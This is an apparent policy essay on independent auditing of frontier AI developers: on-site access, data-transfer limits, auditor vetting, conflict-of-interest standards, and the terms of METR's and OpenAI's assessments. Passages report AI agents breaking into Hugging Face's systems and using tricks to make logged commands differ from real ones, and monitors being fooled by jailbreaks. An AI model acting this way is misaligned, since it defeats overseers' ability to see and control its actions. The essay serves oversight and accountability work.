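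A human who reads 10,000 private messages will remember some of them, but an AI reviewer doesn't have to keep any. If the reviewer can only answer "no concern", "minor concern", "serious concern" or "cannot tell", its verdict also reveals very little about the messages, as long as the auditor can ask only a limited number of questions.

The verdict may be wrong, though, and a developer could try to make it wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that METR reliably fooled Anthropic's monitoring models with basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, even when METR had warned the monitors about the attack. A dishonest developer could hide similar text in its records. Reviewers can also make mistakes without being deceived. METR and Redwood Research used AI agents for much of their analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents were often unreliable.

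Auditors could measure an automated reviewer's accuracy by adding invented records whose correct verdicts they know. A human should also read a random sample of the real records. Until automated reviewers become much harder to fool, they will be more useful for choosing which records a human should read than for replacing the human.

### Rooms on site and staff-like accounts

An isolated room lets auditors read sensitive records without taking copies. The courts' arrangements for reading source code are one of many precedents. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to their systems, and visitors to some American intelligence facilities must hand in their electronic devices. To run the model, an AI auditor would also need a terminal connected to the developer's data centre.

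An auditor in the room can examine records in detail but may see only the ones the developer chose to provide. Embedding auditors with the developer reduces this problem by letting them search systems and question staff themselves. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. If auditors ask for more, the developer should agree or give a specific reason for refusing.

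During its three weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that the monitoring system missed work that AI agents delegated to other agents, in addition to the misclassified activity described earlier. Anthropic fixed this gap within a day. An auditor who only read a description of the system might never have noticed the gap, because the description would presumably have covered what the system was supposed to do.

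Auditors who work on site may still lack deep access. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that could make the recorded commands differ from the real ones. With access to the underlying systems, the investigators could have checked the transcripts against another source.

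### What a limit on transfers can protect

A developer can limit how much data leaves an auditor's workspace. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would take 100 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But a valuable training insight may fit in a sentence of 200 characters (about 200 bytes). The same limit would let through 50 million such sentences a day.

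Even for weights, the limit is weaker than it looks. If five auditors each have their own allowance, a thief who controls all five accounts needs only 20 days, so the limit should apply to the whole team. A thief might also accept a lower-quality copy, and compressing each weight from 16 bits to four, as in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, would cut the 100 days to 25. An embedded auditor may stay longer than that, so the developer should also monitor the running total.

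A limit of ten gigabytes a day is also far too high to prevent distillation. At roughly four bytes per token, about 2.5 billion tokens of the model's answers could leave each day. Auditors seldom need to take out that much. With a limit of 10 megabytes a day, which is enough for a long report, copying one terabyte would take about 270 years.

No practical limit would stop an auditor from taking out one sentence or remembering it. So to protect its know-how, the developer has to consider who the auditors are, what they see and what they do next.

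### Vetting, supervision and separation

The RUSI taskforce focuses on remote access and GovAI's paper focuses on work inside the developer's offices, but their recommendations largely agree. Both favour vetting auditors, giving them only the access their task requires, logging what they do and controlling what they take away. For on-site work, Charnock and colleagues also recommend company-managed devices, as well as the cooling-off periods and separation from unrelated work described earlier. The taskforce also recommends that contracts require auditors to destroy data after the audit and report any security breach.

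Some of these precautions would weaken the audit if the developer applied them too strictly. Separation is the hardest to get right, because auditors who overhear conversations may learn trade secrets but may also learn of risks that nobody thought to mention. A developer could keep auditors out of meetings about future products but let them attend any meeting about safety, monitoring or incidents. If a meeting covers both, the developer should let the auditor stay and rely on the confidentiality agreement to protect the product information.

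Supervision can also make staff less open. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may censor themselves around auditors or move sensitive discussions to channels the auditors cannot see. This is another reason to let auditors interview staff alone, even if the developer closely supervises the auditors' access to dangerous systems.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that lawyers could review auditors' notes before they leave or that a third party could hold them, but warn that too much control by the developer would undermine the auditor's independence. A third party is the better choice because it could remove passwords or training details on an agreed list and keep the original in case the auditor and developer later disagree about its contents.

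Notes can also become public through the courts. Charnock and colleagues describe how an American court ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's opponents in a lawsuit could obtain an AI auditor's records the same way. Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors tell the developer about such a demand where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Destroying notes early would reduce this risk, but it would remove the evidence needed to check the auditor's work.

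GovAI's paper recommends continuous assessments because developers' systems change quickly. Continuous assessments avoid the need to set up access again for each audit and let auditors check whether a fix still works months later. But they also give auditors more time to learn secrets and befriend staff. The paper suggests that auditors' colleagues who are not embedded with the developer should periodically review the findings. If these reviewers saw only the evidence for the main conclusions, they could do this without learning most of the secrets.

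### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

Auditors have secrets too, including their test questions and methods for finding flaws. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly. A developer that logs everything to prevent leaks will also record the tests, and can prepare for them next time.

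Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of an auditor's 500 questions. The developer finds the questions in its logs and trains the model to refuse those exact ones. When the auditor reuses them, the model passes, but it would still fail about 50 of 500 new questions of the same kind. This can also happen by accident if logged questions end up in training data. Auditors should therefore keep some questions in reserve and compare the model's results on old and new ones. A much higher failure rate on the new questions would suggest that the developer had fixed the model's answers only to the old ones.

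Enclaves can keep an auditor's questions secret from the developer, as in the Gemini test, but the developer then cannot check them for misuse. The RUSI taskforce recommends reviewing the pattern of an auditor's queries for signs that someone is trying to copy the model's abilities. The developer could instead limit how many answers the enclave releases, or have the enclave check for suspicious patterns and release only a warning.

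Embedded auditors have more trouble hiding their tests because they use the developer's systems and may need its staff to help. Charnock and colleagues suggest marking auditors' test traffic so that it does not set off false alarms. But if the monitoring system can read the mark, a developer could make the system stricter during tests. A safer design would have a few people keep a separate list of tests and consult it only after the system has raised an alarm.

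Predictable timing can also let a developer prepare for a test. A developer that expects a visit every March can tidy its records in February. Charnock and colleagues consider unannounced checks but note that vetting, devices and supervision take time to arrange. A developer could vet a pool of auditors and set up their accounts in advance, so that a spot check would need little notice.

The developer still needs logs to investigate leaks, but its model-building teams do not need to read them. Automatic alarms could track the amount and destination of data without showing anyone the test questions. An independent custodian could keep the full logs encrypted and decrypt the relevant part only if an alarm sounded or someone reported a leak. The custodian would have both sides' secrets, so it would need at least as much security as the auditor.

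## The terms on which AI auditors work today

So far, auditors have had deep access to frontier developers only by agreement. Contracts therefore determine what auditors see, who covers their costs and what they may publish, and the developer has more bargaining power because it can refuse the audit. Governments have begun to ask for outside audits, and auditors have proposed standards for them, but both still leave a lot for auditors and developers to negotiate.

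### What governments ask for

Illinois was the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

An auditor can be independent in one sense and not in another. It might own no shares in the developer but still rely on the developer to renew its contract every year. Requiring developers to hire an independent auditor also does not settle whether the auditor can show the state disputed evidence, or whether the developer can remove that evidence from the report as a trade secret. Illinois has time to address these questions before 2028. If it doesn't, developers and auditors will probably copy the contracts they are signing now.

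AI developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. A developer can go without an evaluator if it has searched for a suitable one and found none. This exception is generous because the field has so few evaluators. The code says that evaluators should have appropriate access, but describes this access only in general terms. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators need to be.

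The Commission may get much better access for its own evaluations. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. More detailed draft rules add model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access a developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft partly because it would make long legal battles over access less likely. But the draft concerns the Commission's powers, so a private auditor working under the code would still have to negotiate for access.

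The voluntary American pledge to hire auditors by 31 December comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge by the companies to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", so an evaluator that runs a few tests on a finished model might satisfy it. The pledge does not determine what the auditor may see or publish.

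OpenAI says the four embedded pilots it announced in November fulfil the promise it made to the White House in the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he points out that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the public on 12 September.

### Standards that auditors have proposed

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues, who described the four levels of audit, also suggested in January 2026 that auditors disclose financial ties to developers, observe cooling-off periods and work under standard terms of engagement. They recommended looking for ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

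Standard terms may be valuable because an auditor can more easily refuse a developer's demands when it can point to terms the whole profession uses. If each auditor negotiates alone, a developer can turn away one that insists on publishing its findings and hire another that doesn't, much as Vale allegedly did with the firms that certified its dams.

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard of this kind. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs. Its first standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Evaluators fill in its checklist for each evaluation, so that readers can compare the conditions of different audits. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR has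 used the standard for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce for a report on mental health.

The Forum's open letter of September 2026 asks for more specific protections for embedded evaluators. Apart from the ban on pay that depends on findings, the AI Evaluator Forum sets out five groups of conditions:

- **Independence.** A developer should not own or govern the evaluator, or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should have full editorial control.
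- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should bring in more than one organisation and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms, and to speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer may ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in areas such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
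- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need some protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they criticise the company.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive customer data, and talk to staff one to one.

The funding condition is the most difficult. A developer can promise not to sue, but it can't credibly promise to keep paying an auditor it has come to dislike. That promise would have to come from a donor, a regulator or a common fund. The exception for intellectual property is wide, since most of what an embedded auditor sees could fall under it. The letter does not specify who decides whether an interest is "critical", and a lot depends on that.

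### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest checklist

AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this covers only current jobs. An auditor could have left the developer last month, or have a job offer from it, and truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look back further. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

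He found that an evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which METR published ahead of the company's planned stock market listing, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also found that a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating one of OpenAI's models, and that another researcher left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the move.

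Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. But disclosing job talks is a weaker remedy than giving the auditor other work until the talks end, which is usually possible. Credit analysts who joined companies they had rated were favouring those companies before they moved.

AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but it doesn't bar the developer's competitors from doing so. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares a competitor holds. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An auditor controlled by a competitor might be too harsh rather than too lenient,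 and the competitor could learn the developer's secrets.

To show how the gaps could combine, Bak-Coleman imagines an auditor who used to work at a developer and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father, an investor in the developer, owns the charity that funds the auditor. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. No question on the checklist would reveal any of these ties. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an auditor's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot deal with an auditor's hope of being invited back.

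Better wording could fix most of these problems, but the last one will remain as long as the developer decides who gets access.

The Forum can partly answer this by pointing to AEF-1's general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The rule would seem to cover a job offer or a sister's shares, even though the checklist has no questions about them. But many people disclose only what is covered by a form's questions, and adding questions about the past four years, pending job offers, close relatives and donors would take perhaps half a page in a document of about 19 pages. People involved in the project had referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after he criticised the Forum in an earlier post. The Forum was more modest about the standard in its September letter, calling it one example and saying that far more work is needed.

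Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". He shows that auditors have ties to developers, but not that these ties changed a finding. He is right, though, that readers can't judge whether they did without knowing about the ties. Laboratory research also suggests that a disclosure rule would do some good here, because people can often avoid these conflicts.

### From secret terms to published ones

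In 2025, outside testers worked under much stricter confidentiality. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the contracts they signed. Testers could publish research using their results only after OpenAI had reviewed the publication and approved it in writing. Anything they produced by testing an unreleased model was OpenAI's confidential information until the model came out. One excerpt made the contract's terms confidential too, so a tester who thought them unreasonable might not have been able to tell readers why.

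Another, less restrictive excerpt ended most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempted academic work based on the public version of a product. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, in money or in free use of its models, and said no payment depended on the results. Some testers declined. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

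OpenAI said it reviewed publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An approval right gives the company more power than the pre-publication fact-checking that journalists and academics often do, which is good practice. If OpenAI and an auditor disagree about whether a model "deceived" a user or made a mistake, OpenAI can call the auditor's conclusion inaccurate and withhold approval. OpenAI did let several testers publish, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on o1.

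Developers also had to approve the non-public information in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote each developer a private report before publishing the joint one, which drew partly on the three weeks one METR staff member spent at Anthropic in March.

That summer, METR worked with OpenAI on a test of the company's monitoring and on the Hugging Face investigation. During the investigation, METR worked on site but could not query the model involved.

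In October 2026, METR was still publishing work under the older kind of terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. They had only the company's internal report to work from and called their review relatively lightweight. They said they expected future work to have different terms.

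Letting the reviewers disclose Anthropic's veto was better than keeping the contract's terms secret, because readers could allow for the possibility that the reviewers had been cautious in what they wrote. But if Anthropic had used the veto, there would have been no published review to disclose it. A right to disclose the terms is therefore much more useful when the developer can't also block publication.

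### METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic

METR's next assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was much larger. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

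METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what it had to leave out. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on redacted information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

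Readers can therefore check some parts of the report more easily than others. METR published its analysis of test scores, which put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier one. Varying the method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can debate which figure is best, but they can't assess the redacted evidence in the same way. Their scrutiny would be useful there, because METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

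Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a safety reason, if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous, but a company that only cared about staying ahead would also want to remove such information. Because both motives would lead to the same redactions, an outsider can't tell which one was behind them. An independent reviewer with access to the full report could at least judge whether each redacted passage would have helped a competitor.

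Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally against relying on auditors' private judgement. She says the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to "verify" safety the way an accountant verifies a set of books. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If experts can't yet agree on how to read the evidence, publishing only their conclusions stops other researchers from improving the methods.

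Her argument applies less to narrow factual questions, such as how much computing power a training run used or whether a company ran a test it claims to have run. An auditor can confirm the answers, and readers lose little if the supporting records stay private. Readers lose much more when the evidence needs a lot of interpretation, as with the question METR studied.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had supplied a private version of the report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The criticism is mild, but an auditor set on pleasing the developer would probably have left it out.

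Anthropic said in October that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a large consulting company, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, but its operational independence is more doubtful because it needs Anthropic's offices, equipment and models to do this work. A consultancy that also earns money by helping customers use a developer's models may have the kind of significant business that the Forum's letter would rule out.

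### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its pilots on 16 November 2026. It says assessors can access some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The four organisations have quite different tasks.

Apollo Research has the largest team. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. The investigation will cover training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of the models. If all six work full time, that comes to about 100 person-weeks (6 × 17), compared with roughly 28 for METR's assessment of Anthropic (2.5 × 11). Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

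METR plans two assessments of OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The second would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but the two have only a preliminary agreement on it.

Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will see selected tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

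Goodfire works more like a consultant. It mainly helps OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and it writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as a fourth audit.

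The table compares the terms of these pilots with those of METR's autumn assessment.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff interviews and internal data on the pace of research | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
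| Approval of the auditor's staff | Unclear | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Company attestation | Unclear | Apollo needs it to publish what staff say, unless it can establish the fact independently |
| Cooling-off period | Unclear | Part of OpenAI's protocol |
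| Escalation | Unclear | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Publication | Main conclusions free; METR could say which findings relied on redacted evidence | Public reports, but no results from Transluce on internal-only models |

Both developers let auditors explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its agreement. These explanations make excessive redaction embarrassing for the developer, because a report full of admitted gaps will worry readers. But readers still do not learn what was redacted, and a developer that expects a very damaging finding may prefer the embarrassment to disclosing it.

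### Company attestation

Apollo's most unusual term governs what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that their team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this if it finds a record of the decision or if OpenAI formally confirms it, which is called a company attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

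The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can misremember or repeat a rumour, and a company should be able to correct mistakes before they appear in a public report. But OpenAI could decline to attest to a statement either because it is false or because it is true and awkward. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined but not why, so they couldn't tell which refusals should concern them.

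The request for an attestation might also reveal who spoke. If only three engineers knew about the skipped test, their manager could easily guess which of them had talked to Apollo. OpenAI's staff may be particularly nervous about this after the company dismissed a researcher who had been METR's contact. Apollo can reduce the risk by treating what people tell it as a clue and looking for written evidence before it asks OpenAI to confirm anything. This will work best if Apollo can search the company's records without having to explain what it is looking for.

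### Approval, escalation and unreleased models

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds for an objection, and a developer shouldn't have to admit someone about to join a rival. But a developer could use the same power to keep out a well-known critic. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it would help readers if auditors also reported when staff were rejected, without naming them.

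If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then go to senior executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This is better than leaving the decision to the managers of the team under review, and it gives Transluce something like the board access the Forum's letter asks for. The committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, though Transluce describes it as independent. Nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule a redaction, as a judge could in a patent case.

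The ban on publishing results from internal-only models may prove the most important limit. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so some of the most serious dangers arise before customers use a model. Transluce can look for such dangers and tell the committee about them, but its public report will cover only released models. OpenAI's contracts in 2025 had a similar restriction, which ended for each model when OpenAI released it, so results from a model that was never released would stay restricted.

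A developer has some reason to be secretive about an unreleased model, because rivals could learn from detailed results what it can do and when a new product might appear. But an auditor could publish a simple conclusion, such as whether an internal model tried to deceive its overseers more often than the public one, without giving test scores or describing the model. OpenAI could still use its redaction right to remove any detail that revealed too much, so a complete ban seems stricter than necessary.

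### The dispute over OpenAI's limits

NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He is also glad that the pilots are happening, because nobody forced OpenAI to run them and it chose credible partners. Transluce accepts the main criticism of its pilot, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

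Apollo's position shows how little bargaining power an auditor has. In September it argued that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted "scoped rules of access" at OpenAI. Accepting was probably right, because Apollo will still see much more than it could from outside and can tell readers about the limits. But if every auditor reasons this way, a developer can offer each of them less than they say they need.

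OpenAI has defended its restrictions mainly by citing confidentiality and security. It said in 2025 that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share information it would otherwise withhold, and that sensitive access needs strict security. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a protocol for the pilots that includes a secure on-site environment and periods of responsible disclosure before publication.

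The concern about security is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A small non-profit will struggle to defend itself as well as a large developer can, and every auditor with deep access gives attackers another target.

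However, this supports some of OpenAI's limits much better than others. It is a good reason to make auditors work on company devices in OpenAI's offices, where the secrets can stay off the auditor's own network, and to withhold the model weights from anyone who doesn't need them. It does not explain why an auditor inside those offices should see only selected evaluations or be barred from publishing a general finding about an internal model. Those limits mainly protect commercial secrets or OpenAI's reputation, and the company would have to defend them on those grounds.

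OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before auditors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among seven principles the company put forward in September. A delay makes sense if an auditor has found a way around a safeguard, because publishing it at once would help people misuse the model. But the delay needs a fixed end. If it lasts until the problem is fixed, the developer can keep an embarrassing finding private by working slowly. The Forum's letter asks for a time limit on redaction for a similar reason.

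Some critics object less to the limits than to OpenAI picking its own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies selected. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would still need some way to make developers give evaluators access.

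OpenAI can fairly reply that these are only pilots and that it is sensible to start small. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce's report on the first six weeks will list the requests that OpenAI turned down, so outsiders can judge whether OpenAI means to go further by checking whether the next agreement grants those requests.
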